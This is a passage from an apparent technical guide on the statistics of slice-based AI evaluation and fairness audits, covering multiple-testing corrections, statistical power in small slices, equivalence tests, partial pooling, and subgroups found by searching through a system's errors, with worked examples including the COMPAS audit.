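Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when slices overlap. If an evaluator accidentally entered the same slice twice under different names, Bonferroni would count it as two tests, although the second adds no new chance of error. The permutation max-T test uses the data to work out how much the overlap matters:

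1. For each slice, divide the gap by its standard error. This is its T.
2. Shuffle the pass and fail marks among all the examples, leaving the slice labels where they are. In the shuffled data, failures have nothing to do with slices.
3. Recalculate T for every slice and write down only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. The corrected p-value for a slice is the share of shuffles in which the largest T was at least as big as that slice's original T. Flag the slice if this is 0.05 or less.

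If two slices share most of their examples, their T values rise and fall together in every shuffle, so they raise the largest T by less than two separate slices would. A step-down version, similar to Holm's procedure, compares each slice's T with the largest shuffled T among only that slice and those ranked below it. The R function *mt.maxT* uses this version.

Holm gives an example in which researchers compare nine treatments with a single control group, so an unusual control group affects all nine comparisons. Under Bonferroni, the largest test statistic has to reach 2.71. A test that allows for the shared control group requires only 2.54, which raises the p-value threshold from 0.0056 to about 0.008. Comparisons between slices and a shared reference group overlap in the same way.

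Max-T requires the original results, so an evaluator cannot run it with only the ten p-values. It also does not directly test whether a gap exceeds the five-point margin, because shuffling simulates a system with no gaps.

### Choosing the family

Statisticians call the set of tests that share an error rate a family, and every correction depends on its size. Benjamini and Hochberg discuss a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. They sort its 40 hypotheses into four families, one of which covers deaths and 14 other events after treatment. The difference in deaths had a p-value of 0.0095, and the trial's investigators concluded that one treatment substantially reduced deaths. In a family of 15, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0033, so the difference is not significant. It is significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because its p-value is the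 fourth smallest in the family and the threshold for that rank is 0.013. It would also be significant under Bonferroni in a family of five or fewer tests.

Someone who wants a particular result can exploit this. An auditor who wants more flags could publish the ten slices as five reports on two slices each. The Bonferroni threshold in each report would be 0.025, and the number of flags would rise from two to five. If no slice had a real gap and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false flag across the five reports would be about 22%.

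A company that wants to hide a finding could do the reverse and add 50 slices that nobody has any reason to worry about, such as questions that begin with a particular letter. If none of those has a p-value below 0.05, the smallest p-value on the original list no longer passes with 60 tests, and none of the three procedures flags any slice.

Padding the list of slices can also make Benjamini-Hochberg flag more of them. Suppose an auditor adds 20 slices where everyone knows the system fails, such as questions in languages it does not support. The slice with a p-value of 0.041 now ranks 26th of 30, its threshold rises to 0.043, and the procedure flags it. The FDR across all flagged slices is still at most 5%, but most of those slices are obvious failures, so any errors are likely to be among the flags that readers care about.

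A reasonable rule is to put tests in the same family if they support the same conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg consider FWER control important when one mistake could make the overall conclusion wrong, as with "The system works equally well in all ten languages." Evaluators can prevent most abuse by publishing the slices and families before they run the system. If they also report every p-value, readers who disagree with the choice of family can redo the correction.

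### Testing from the top down

Evaluators can also limit the number of tests by starting with broad questions and running narrower tests only where there seems to be a difference. They might begin with an omnibus test of whether failure rates differ anywhere, then test broad slices such as women or older users, and then test the intersections within the broad slices that showed a significant difference.

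The evaluator has to decide how to divide the allowed error rate among the stages before testing. In one valid scheme, the evaluator runs the omnibus test at the 5% level and continues only if it is significant, then tests all the broad slices at a family-wise error rate (FWER) of 2.5% and all the intersections at another 2.5%. If there are no real differences, a false flag requires a false positive in the omnibus test, which has at most a 5% chance. If there are real differences, a significant omnibus result is correct, and the two later stages together have at most a 5% chance of producing a false flag.

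Closed testing is a more general method in which the evaluator tests every combination of slices and flags a slice only if the tests reject every combination that includes it. Hommel (1988) explains that using Bonferroni tests for the combinations leads directly to Holm's procedure.

Top-down testing can miss a problem that averages out at either of the upper levels. Suppose a system fails on 30% of questions from young women and older men, and on 20% of those from young men and older women. If the four groups are the same size, the failure rate is 25% for women, men, younger users and older users. No broad slice stands out, so the evaluator never tests the intersections.

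The omnibus test can also miss one bad slice among many good ones. For example, a system might be tested on 100 slices of 100 questions each, and fail 20% of the questions in 99 slices but 40% in the other. The standard omnibus test, a chi-square test, adds up how far each slice's failure rate is from the average, relative to the noise. With no real differences, the total would be around 99, and it has to exceed 123 to be significant at the 5% level. The bad slice adds about 24 on average, so the omnibus test would miss it about half the time. Separate one-sided tests of each slice, with Bonferroni's correction, would find it about 87% of the time.

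Omnibus tests do better than separate tests when many slices differ a little. If the system failed on 17% of questions in half the slices and 23% in the other half, the omnibus test would be significant more than 90% of the time, while the separate tests would usually detect nothing. But as Zhang and Gao note about trials, rejecting a null hypothesis that covers everyone shows only that the treatment affected somebody. An evaluator worried about one badly served group should not require a significant omnibus result before running other tests.

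### Flagging and certifying

None of these procedures shows that the slices it leaves unflagged are acceptable. Holm points out that accepting a null hypothesis is not a discovery, because the test does not limit the chance of accepting it wrongly.

With a margin of five points, flagging a slice requires evidence that its gap is larger than five points, and certifying it requires evidence that the gap is smaller. Many slices will meet neither requirement. In the earlier example, the ten-point gap with 200 questions in each group was not significantly above five points, but it is no evidence that the true gap is below five.

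Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed separate methods for the two tasks and applied them to COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Their data included COMPAS risk ratings for 6,781 people and whether each person reoffended within two years. They crossed race, sex and age to form 58 groups (48 in the paper's section on flagging) and looked for groups whose false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, was more than five percentage points above average.

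To flag groups, they use the bootstrap, a method that estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the existing data:

1. Draw 6,781 people at random from the data, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate each group's gap and record how far it is from the original gap.
3. Repeat this many times (500 in their simulations), and use the typical size of these differences as the group's standard error.
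4. Subtract the five-point margin from the original gap, divide by the standard error and convert the result to a p-value.
5. Apply Benjamini-Hochberg to all the p-values, with the FDR set at 10%.

For example, a group with a 12-point gap and a standard error of three points would have a score of (12 − 5)/3 = 2.33, which gives a p-value of about 0.01.

Groups such as "women" and "women under 25" overlap, so tests on them are not independent. Cherian and Candès prove that the FDR limit still holds in large samples if each outcome is either right or wrong and the target rate is known in advance. In the COMPAS audit they had to estimate the average rate from the same data, but they expect the limit to hold there too.

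The audit flagged nearly every group under 25. Earlier work on COMPAS had focused on its higher false positive rate for Black defendants. This audit traced that gap to younger Black defendants and suggested that COMPAS overestimates the risk of young people in general.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

For certification, Cherian and Candès want no false certificates at all in most audits. They calculate a bound on each group's gap so that, with 90% or 95% probability, all the bounds are correct together. An evaluator can then certify any group whose upper bound is below the margin. The steps for an upper bound are:

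1. Resample the data as before and recalculate every group's gap.
2. For each group, take the amount by which the new gap falls below the original one, and multiply it by the group's share of the original data and its share of the new sample.
3. Keep only the largest result across all the groups.
4. Repeat many times, and take the value that 95% of these results fall below. Call it t*.
5. Calculate each group's bound as

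upper bound = observed gap + t* / (group's share of the data)².

As in the max-T test, keeping only the largest result allows for both the number of groups and their overlap.

The multiplication in step 2 prevents a few very small groups from determining t* for everybody. The gap in a group of three people, for example, can change wildly from one sample to the next. But dividing by the squared share in step 5 makes the bounds for small groups far too wide. For a group with 10% of the data, the amount added to the gap is 100 times what it would be for the whole dataset, when ordinary sampling error would justify only about three times.

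They therefore rescale the calculation so that the bounds widen at the ordinary rate for groups above a chosen size, such as 1% of the data. Smaller groups get wider bounds than usual. By their formula, the amount added for a group with 0.5% of the data is about 2.8 times what ordinary sampling error would suggest. The method still gives a bound for such a group, but it will rarely be tight enough to certify anything.

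They used these bounds to examine a claim about COMPAS by its developer, Northpointe. The company had defended the program by citing its positive predictive value, the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. With 90% confidence, this share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, so a high-risk rating was not less accurate for Black defendants. That calculation involved only one comparison. Simultaneous intervals for all 58 groups supported Northpointe's claim of equal predictive value for several Black subgroups, but not all. Using the flagging method with a five-point margin, they also found lower-than-average predictive value for women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each of these groups contains the next, so the three flags may reflect a single problem.

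Cherian and Candès give flags a looser guarantee because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. Someone may investigate unnecessarily after a false flag, but may stop a needed investigation after a false certificate. Cherian and Candès also expect most groups to be within the margin, which makes it natural to measure false flags as a share of all flags.

In their simulations, however, the looser guarantee held up better in small samples. With the FDR set at 10%, the actual rate never exceeded 4.5%, even with 100 observations. Certificates were less reliable. Their target error rate was also 10%, but in a simulation where every group was exactly at the limit, and so none deserved a certificate, at least one group received one in 14.5% of audits with 100 observations and 17% with 400. The rate fell below the target only with 1,600 observations. Evaluators with small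 datasets should therefore be more careful with certificates than the stated error rate suggests.

### Empirical likelihood

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests a proposed set of gaps without the bootstrap. The method gives each observation a weight so that the weighted data show exactly those gaps, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. The more unequal the weights have to be, the worse the proposed gaps fit the data. In large samples, the measure of inequality follows a chi-square distribution, which gives a p-value.

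In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 observations, their 95% confidence regions contained the true gaps 91% to 95% of the time, and at least 94% of the time in the largest samples. The bootstrap bounds of Cherian and Candès did so 89% to 93% of the time. This shortfall did not shrink as the samples grew, even though the bootstrap method should be exact in large samples. One possible explanation is that the comparison applied a bound designed for one side to both sides, which would give about 90% coverage.

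The new method has two versions. In simulations with ten groups and 4,000 observations, the faster version took about two seconds, the slower one 28 minutes and the bootstrap 50 minutes. If those times cover all 2,000 simulated audits, the bootstrap took about 1.5 seconds per audit, so the speedup matters mainly to people who run thousands of audits.

Its certificates mean much less, because Tang and colleagues certify a model as fair whenever a test does not reject the hypothesis that every gap is zero. A system that fails on four of ten questions in one slice and on 20% of questions elsewhere would receive a certificate, because ten questions are too few to make that difference significant. The test also covers all groups jointly, and such an omnibus test can miss one bad group among many good ones. Their proof that flagging controls the FDR applies only to groups that do not overlap.

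Their own COMPAS audit used a margin of one point. It flagged women under 25 and white defendants over 45 for a lower-than-average predictive value. It did not flag women as a whole, whom Cherian and Candès had flagged with a margin of five points, although a smaller margin should normally produce more flags. The two teams did not use exactly the same records, which may explain some of the difference.

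### The case against correction

Correcting for the number of tests can seem to penalize auditors for being thorough. Suppose one auditor tests a single slice, gets a p-value of 0.01 and flags it. A second auditor gets the same p-value for that slice from the same data, but also tests 19 other slices. This lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, so the second auditor does not flag the slice. The evidence about that slice is the same in both audits, but the system looks better in the second because the auditor tested more slices.

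Correction also affects incentives differently in audits than in drug trials. A drug company gains from a false claim that its drug works, so correction restrains the party with the most to gain from an error. In an audit that looks for failures, correction restrains the critic, and the AI company benefits from every real gap the audit misses.

Benjamini and Hochberg accept part of this argument. In their simulations, every method lost power as the number of tests grew. They also argue that controlling the family-wise error rate (FWER) is often unnecessary, because a conclusion that rests on many findings can still be correct if a few of them are wrong.

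But the two auditors have equally good evidence only if both had a reason to look at that slice. If the second auditor picked it because it had the smallest of 20 p-values, the result is much weaker evidence. With 20 independent tests and no real gaps, the smallest p-value would be 0.01 or less about 18% of the time. An auditor who suspects a particular slice can say so in advance and give it half of the 0.05 error rate. Its threshold is then 0.025, however many other slices share the other half. Auditors who correct for multiple tests can still publish an unflagged slice's failure rate with its confidence interval.

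Correction also makes it harder for a developer to certify slices. Suppose the reference group's failure rate is known to be 20%, the margin is five points, and a slice's observed failure rate is also 20%. Certifying that slice alone with 95% confidence takes about 175 questions. Certifying 50 such slices together, using Bonferroni's correction, takes about 610 questions per slice.

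## What small slices can and cannot show

Few evaluations have hundreds of questions for every slice. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes. Of these, 2,689 are women, 620 of the women are over 80, and six of those 620 are Hispanic. Splitting the patients by sex, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories gives 32 groups, nearly half of which have fewer than 25 patients.

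### Power with 50 questions

Suppose an AI system fails on 20% of questions from non-native speakers and 10% of everyone else's. An evaluation has 50 questions from non-native speakers and 950 from other users. The standard error of the measured gap is

√(0.20 × 0.80/50 + 0.10 × 0.90/950) = √(0.00320 + 0.00009) = 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points. To be significant at the 0.05 level, the measured gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, which is just over 11 points. The true gap is only ten points, so the evaluation will miss it more often than not. Its power is

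P(Z > 1.96 − 10/5.74) = P(Z > 0.22) = 41%,

where Z follows a standard normal distribution. If the evaluator tests 50 slices and uses Bonferroni's correction, the threshold falls to 0.001. The measured gap then has to be at least 3.29 standard errors, or almost 19 points, and the power drops to 6%.

For 80% power at the 0.05 level, the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). The standard error can therefore be at most 10/2.80 = 3.57 points. With 950 questions from other users, the slice needs

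0.16 / (0.0357² − 0.00009) ≈ 135 questions.

With the correction for 50 slices, the true gap has to be 4.13 standard errors, and the slice needs about 325 questions.

These calculations treat the measured gap as normally distributed, which is only roughly true when a slice has about ten failures. They also calculate the standard error from each group's own failure rate. Many standard tests calculate it as if both groups had the same failure rate, which lowers it from 5.7 points to 4.4. Power is then a little over 55% without the correction and about 20% with it, and the slice sizes needed for 80% power fall to about 100 and 245. An exact test against a known rate of 10%, which avoids the normal approximation, has 56% power without the correction and 11% with it. None of these tests would reliably find a doubled failure rate among 50 slices of this size.

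Large-sample formulas become less reliable as slices get smaller. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, the audit of clinical prediction models, simulates this problem. With 25 patients in a subgroup and no true difference between two models, its procedure detected a difference 61% of the time, while the large-sample formula predicted 29%. The detected and predicted rates were closer in subgroups of about 200 patients or more.

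### Adding the right questions

Almost all the uncertainty in the example comes from the 50 questions in the slice. Even with an unlimited number of questions from other users, the standard error would fall only from 5.74 to 5.66 points. If 5% of users are non-native speakers, an evaluator who samples users at random would need 2,700 questions to get 135 from the slice and 6,500 to get 325. Collecting 85 or 275 more questions from non-native speakers would reach the same slice sizes with far fewer questions.

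Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013) studied the same problem in trials in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor*. If a fraction p of the patients belong to one subgroup, the variance of the estimated interaction is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)]. A trial with a 10/90 split therefore needs about 2.8 times as many patients as one with a 50/50 split. In their simulations, fixing the number of patients from each subgroup in advance kept the power at the planned 80%, but a trial that does this may have to turn patients away once a subgroup is full. An AI evaluator can usually write more questions instead, then reweight the overall score so that the enlarged slice counts only for its share of users.

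The extra questions should also come from different people. If ten people ask five questions each, and results for the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 50 questions contain about as much information as 23 independent ones. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed tests of five commercial speech-recognition systems that used 4,282 snippets of speech from only 105 speakers. When they treated each snippet as independent, they found strong evidence of an interaction between race and gender (p < 0.001). When they averaged the results for each speaker first, they still found clear evidence of separate race and gender gaps, but not of an interaction.

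### Why interactions need even more data

A trial's interaction test needs more data than a test of a slice gap, because each of the two effects it compares is already a difference. Take a trial of N patients in which half get the treatment and half of each treatment group are women. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, the standard errors are

overall effect: 2σ/√N

women's effect minus men's effect: 4σ/√N.

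The overall effect has a smaller standard error than the interaction because it is calculated from two averages, each based on half the patients, while the interaction is calculated from four averages, each based on a quarter of them.

Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, found by simulation that a trial with 80% power to detect the overall effect had only 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size. Raising that to 80% required four times as many patients. Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, found that detecting an interaction smaller than a fifth of the overall effect required a sample at least 100 times as large.

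The statistician Andrew Gelman proposed a factor of sixteen in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). He assumed that a typical interaction is half the size of the overall effect. Halving the size of the interaction quadruples the required sample again, and a trial with 80% power for the overall effect has only 10% power for the interaction. Gelman's follow-up with the same title (2023) shows how much the factor depends on that assumption:

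| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Average effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same |

In general, detecting an interaction takes 4/r² times as much data as detecting the average effect, where r is the interaction divided by the average effect. In the word-guessing study by Ryan and colleagues, fine-tuning helped more with American than with Indian English, and the difference was about 0.63 times the average improvement. By this formula, detecting that difference takes about ten times as much data as detecting the average improvement.

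For AI systems, these factors matter when an evaluator asks whether an update affected one group more than another, but not when the evaluator measures a slice gap on a single system. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 10% to 20% for non-native speakers and leaves it at 10% for everyone else. If the evaluator tests each version on a separate set of questions, with 50 from non-native speakers and 950 from everyone else, the standard error of the interaction is 7.2 points. The power to detect the interaction is 28%, compared with 41% for detecting the gap in the new version alone.

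### Significant gaps are usually exaggerated

In the evaluation with 50 questions from non-native speakers, the measured gap has to be more than 11 points to be significant. The true gap is 10 points, so every significant result overstates it. The significant gaps average 15.4 points. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 slices, they average 21 points, more than twice the true gap.

| Questions in the slice | Power at 0.05 | Average significant gap | Power at 0.001 | Average significant gap |
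|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24% | 20 points | 2% | 29 points |
| 50 | 41% | 15 points | 6% | 21 points |
| 135 | 80% | 11 points | 31% | 14 points |
| 325 | 98% | 10 points | 80% | 11 points |

*The true gap is ten points in every row, and 950 questions come from other users. The figures use the normal approximation.*

The measured gap is unbiased if the evaluator reports it whatever it turns out to be. Reporting only significant results introduces bias, and correcting for multiple tests makes this bias worse because only the most extreme measurements remain significant.

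An exaggerated gap can mislead the people who try to fix it. Suppose the true gap is ten points, but a significant result puts it at 15.4, and developers retrain the system with no effect on the slice. A new test will show a gap of ten points on average, so the retraining will seem to have closed about a third of the gap. The exaggeration also makes follow-up studies too small. An evaluator who believed the 15.4-point estimate would calculate that 65 new questions give 80% power, when they actually give about 51%. If the study fails to replicate the gap, that could look like evidence that the original finding was due to chance.

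*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) discusses an extreme case from a survey of about 2,000 Americans. Girls made up 52% of the babies of participants whom interviewers rated "very attractive" and 44% of the babies of other participants, a statistically significant difference. Real differences in sex ratios between groups are typically less than one percentage point. A survey of this size could detect only differences many times larger than that, so any significant result was bound to grossly exaggerate the real difference. The researcher could also have chosen among about 20 reasonable comparisons.

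### No significant difference does not mean equal performance

The evaluation with 50 questions misses the doubled failure rate 59% of the time. In those cases, reporting "no significant difference" would give non-native speakers false reassurance. If the measured failure rates match the true ones, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 21 percentage points, which includes both no gap and a tripled failure rate.

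Even a measured gap of zero would not rule out a real one. If the system failed on five of the 50 questions, exactly 10%, the confidence interval for the gap would run from about −8.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

This is a common problem for audits with many groups. The audit of clinical prediction models scored 158 patient subgroups on how much two models disagreed about them and how often the patients died. No subgroup met all the criteria for high priority, but *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* warns against treating this as evidence of no important disagreement. Only 57 of the 156 subgroups with a power calculation had enough patients. Three quarters of the subgroups defined by one characteristic were large enough, compared with 31% of those that combined two and none of those that combined three. The highest-scoring subgroup, cardiac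 patients aged 80 or over, had 581 patients and was still too small.

To show that performance is similar, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. It reverses the usual null hypothesis, so the evaluator starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the margin. With a margin of five points, the null hypothesis is

gap ≤ −0.05 or gap ≥ 0.05.

The evaluator runs one test against each limit, both at the 5% level, and declares the groups equivalent only if both tests reject. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and 5 points. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. A small sample widens the interval and makes equivalence harder to show, so an evaluator cannot get a reassuring result by collecting too little data.

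With 50 questions and a measured gap of exactly zero, the 90% interval runs from about −7 to 7 points, so the slice fails the test. With the same measured gap, a slice would need about 110 questions to pass. Even if the true failure rates are equal, the measured gap will rarely be exactly zero, so a slice needs about 455 questions to have an 80% chance of passing.

An evaluator who cares only whether non-native speakers get worse service can drop the test against −5 points. That reduces the number of questions needed to about 290, still more than twice as many as it takes to detect a ten-point gap at the 0.05 level. A wider margin, fixed in advance, would reduce the number further.

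Slices that are too small for either test should get a third verdict, "inconclusive". Herlihy and colleagues did this with their diabetes data. They detected no variation between groups in the false negative rate (the share of readmitted patients whom the model had not selected for extra care), but the confidence intervals were so wide that they concluded only that the samples were too small.

### Partial pooling

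After a pass-or-fail test, it is tempting to use the slice's own failure rate if the gap is significant and the overall rate if it is not. In the example, the estimate for non-native speakers would jump from 10% to over 20% because of one extra failure. Partial pooling avoids the jump by taking a weighted average of the two rates:

estimate = overall rate + w × (slice rate − overall rate)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

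Here τ is the standard deviation of the true failure rates across slices, and s is the standard error of this slice's measured rate. If the true rates vary a lot, or if this slice has plenty of data, w is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the measured rate. If the true rates are very similar and this slice is small, w is close to 0 and the estimate is near the overall rate.

Suppose the overall failure rate is 10%, and true rates vary between slices with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The system fails on 20% of 50 questions in one slice. Using the overall rate to calculate the standard error,

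s² = 0.10 × 0.90/50 = 0.0018, or 4.2 points squared

w = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0018) = 1/3

estimate = 10% + 1/3 × 10% = 13.3%.

Using the slice's own rate to calculate s would give an estimate of about 12%. Either way, the estimate is much closer to 10% than to 20%. When most slices have true rates between 4% and 16%, a measured rate of 20% is more likely to come from a slice whose true rate is moderately high and whose measurement was too high by chance than from a slice whose true rate is 20%.

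The same measured rate counts for more in a larger slice:

| Questions in the slice | Measured rate | w | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0.09 | 10.9% | 5% to 17% |
| 50 | 20% | 0.33 | 13.3% | 9% to 18% |
| 200 | 20% | 0.67 | 16.7% | 13% to 20% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.91 | 19.1% | 17% to 21% |

The ranges come from a standard deviation of s√w around each estimate. For the slice of 50, the standard deviation is about 2.4 points, which implies a 25% chance that the true failure rate is above 15%. This probability is more useful for a decision than "not significant", although it depends on the assumed distribution of slices.

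The evaluator has to estimate τ from the data. Suppose the measured rates for 20 slices of 50 questions each have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, which is a variance of about 27 squared points. Sampling noise accounts for 18 of those, which leaves 9, so the estimate of τ is three points. With only a few slices, this estimate is very uncertain and can easily be zero. Fully Bayesian methods average over a range of plausible values for τ instead of relying on one.

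### Does pooling replace correction?

Gelman and colleagues argue that partial pooling usually makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. Bonferroni's correction leaves the estimates unchanged, whereas pooling moves them towards each other, so the extreme values that cause false alarms shrink the most. In the example, pooling takes the slice of 50 from 2.4 standard errors above the overall rate to 1.4 standard deviations above it, which is no longer close to significant.

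Gelman and colleagues tested the idea with simulations modelled on a study of coaching for a college admissions test in eight schools. The true effects varied between schools with a standard deviation of five points, small compared with the noise. The researchers compared all 28 pairs of schools in 1,000 simulated studies.

| | Separate estimates | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with at least one significant difference | 47% | 5% |
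| Comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Significant comparisons in the right direction | 63% | 89% |

The schools in the simulation did differ, so the 47% is not a false positive rate. The main problem with the separate estimates is that more than a third of their significant differences were in the wrong direction. Pooling removed most of these errors because far fewer differences came out significant.

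Pooling changes little when groups differ a lot. Gelman and colleagues compared mathematics scores between US states, where the true differences are large, and found more differences with a pooled analysis than with one that controlled the false discovery rate. Part of the increase may come from a looser cutoff. They counted a difference whenever it had a 95% probability of being in a given direction, which corresponds to a two-sided threshold of about 0.10.

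Pooling also addresses the complaint that correction penalizes auditors for checking more slices. Extra slices affect the estimate for the first slice only by changing the estimates of the overall rate and the variation between slices. If the slices vary a lot, the estimate for the first slice moves closer to its measured rate.

A Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false flag without assuming anything about how the slices vary. Pooling does not give that guarantee, but it gives good estimates on average across slices if the model of their variation is roughly right. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) describes the treatment of multiple Bayesian comparisons as "still unclear", while noting the argument for hierarchical models, which include this kind of pooling. Gelman and colleagues themselves accept that a classical correction may be reasonable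 when true differences are very close to zero, as with the sex ratios. A correction is still the safer choice for an audit whose readers may quote any single flag as a finding, but pooled estimates are usually more useful for deciding which slices to investigate.

### Pooling in AI evaluations

The structured regression that Herlihy and colleagues developed estimates each group's result using data from groups that share some of its attributes. For Hispanic women over 80, it can use the results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80, as well as medical information such as recent hospital visits. A simple average would pull the estimate towards the rate for all patients. The regression predicts each group's result from these features and includes a separate term for every group, in case its result differs from that prediction. A penalty on the size of the terms keeps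 most of them small. With no penalty, the method returns each group's measured rate, and with a very large one it gives every group the same estimate. Cross-validation, which checks predictions on data left out of the fitting, sets the penalty between those extremes.

To measure its accuracy, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, repeatedly drew test sets of 5,000, and compared each estimate with the true value in the full data. For groups of 25 patients or fewer, structured regression had a much smaller average error than the measured rates on all six performance measures they tried. Two older pooling methods, including one that uses essentially the formula above, did about as well, though structured regression tended to be slightly better for small groups. It also produced confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained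 the true value about as often as they should. Herlihy and colleagues tried the method on only two kinds of data and recommend checking it again before using it on others.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is a much larger analysis that pools people's preferences between chatbots. It recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK for HUMAINE, a framework for comparing language models. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at the same time, then chose the better one or declared a tie. The study covered 28 models and 22 demographic groups, with 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per group. Because each comparison involves two models, an average model appeared in only about 130 to 190 comparisons within a group.

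Their statistical model gives each chatbot a general skill level, then adjusts it for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. It estimates from the data how large the adjustments for each characteristic tend to be, just as τ measures variation between slices. Age mattered most. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. One chatbot, Magistral Medium, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over.

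Rankings can make small differences in preference look large, and Petrova and colleagues report that many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. The statistical model also only adds together separate adjustments for each attribute. If young Black participants disliked a chatbot more than their age and ethnicity would separately suggest, it would have no term for that difference. Pooling across attributes makes small groups easier to estimate, but the evaluator has to decide which kinds of difference the statistical model can represent.

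van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, take a different approach and create artificial test data. They train a generative model on the real test set, use it to produce more examples of a small group, and measure performance on those. In their experiments, this estimated performance on minority groups more accurately than the real test data alone. As with pooling, the improvement comes from patterns in the rest of the data, since generating examples adds no new information about the group. An evaluator who generates 5,000 artificial questions from 50 real ones should not use 5,000 as the sample size in a significance test. van Breugel and colleagues instead train several generative models and use the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty.

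### When a slice is exceptional

Partial pooling can hide the slices that most need attention. Suppose the true failure rate for non-native speakers is 20%, while other slices vary by about three points around 10%. With 50 questions, the pooled estimate will average 13.3%, nearly seven points too low. Pooling makes the estimates for most slices more accurate, but makes the estimate for the worst-served users less accurate. In the speech-recognition results, structured regression likewise pulled the highest error rates, those of Black men, down towards the average, and pulled the lowest, those of white women, up.

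The choice of slices can make this worse. Suppose a company audits ten slices whose true rates have a standard deviation of three points, then adds 50 slices with no real differences. The average variance across all 60 falls from 9 to 1.5 squared points, w falls from 0.33 to 0.08, and the estimate for a slice of 50 with a measured rate of 20% falls from 13.3% to 10.8%. Adding such slices therefore weakens the evidence under pooling as well as under Bonferroni, though for a different reason.

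Evaluators can reduce the problem by pooling each slice towards similar slices instead of the overall average. Gelman and colleagues recommend adding predictors that describe the groups, so that each group's estimate moves towards the value expected from its characteristics. If the system fails about 18% of the time on other slices of non-native speakers, a new slice with a measured failure rate of 20% would get an estimate of about 18.5%, even with only 50 questions. A distribution with heavier tails than the normal also helps, because it allows for an occasional slice that differs greatly from the rest and pulls its estimate in less.

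If the measured rate, its confidence interval and the number of questions are published next to the pooled estimate, readers can see how far pooling moved the estimate from the measured rate. A large difference is a good reason to collect more questions for that slice. If the system still failed on 20% of 500 questions, the pooled estimate would rise to 18.3%, even with no change to the model or its assumptions.

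## Slices found by searching through a system's errors

Partial pooling and corrections for multiple testing both start from a list of slices drawn up in advance. Many slices in evaluation reports instead come from someone reading through the system's failures, or running a program over them, and noticing that a lot of them are, say, long questions that mention a date. If the report then tests that slice and two others, a correction for three tests is too lenient, because the search covered far more than three slices.

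Suppose each question has ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether it is long or mentions a date. A slice can require, exclude or ignore each property, so there are 3^10 − 1 = 59,048 possible slices. The Bonferroni threshold for three tests is about 0.017. Even if the system had no real gaps, up to about 1,000 slices would have p-values below that threshold by chance, so a program that reported the three smallest p-values could easily report three false gaps. The Bonferroni threshold for all 59,048 tests is about 0.0000008.

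Slices that a person finds by reading the failures are harder to test, because nobody can count the slices that person would have reported if the failures had looked different. People also adjust a definition to fit what they see, for example by changing "long" to "over 14 words" because that takes in two more failures. In the extreme case, we would learn nothing about the system from the slice "questions the system got wrong", even though it has a failure rate of 100% and a tiny p-value.

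### Searching trials for subgroups

Trial statisticians have measured how badly an uncontrolled search can go wrong. Virtual Twins, a popular method for finding subgroups, fits one model to treated patients and another to untreated patients. It uses both to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, and the difference between the two predictions is that patient's estimated treatment effect. It then fits a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, to predict the estimated effects from the patients' characteristics. If the tree splits on age, age appears to change the effect.

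In *A permutation procedure to detect heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized clinical trials*, Wolf, Koopmeiners and Vock simulated trials of 1,000 patients in which the treatment had exactly the same effect on everyone. In 99% to 100% of these trials, Virtual Twins, with its settings chosen in standard ways, found at least one characteristic that seemed to change the effect. Because the estimated effects are calculated entirely from the patients' characteristics, the simpler model can use those characteristics to fit errors from the first step as if they were a real pattern.

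Their remedy is to run the whole search on data that cannot contain a real difference, and see how strict the settings must be for it to find nothing:

1. Subtract the average treatment effect from the outcomes of the treated patients.
2. Shuffle which patients count as treated.
3. Estimate the effects again, and find the smallest penalty on complexity at which the simpler model reports no differences.
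4. Repeat many times, and take the penalty that is large enough in 95% of the shuffles.
5. Run the search on the real data with that penalty.

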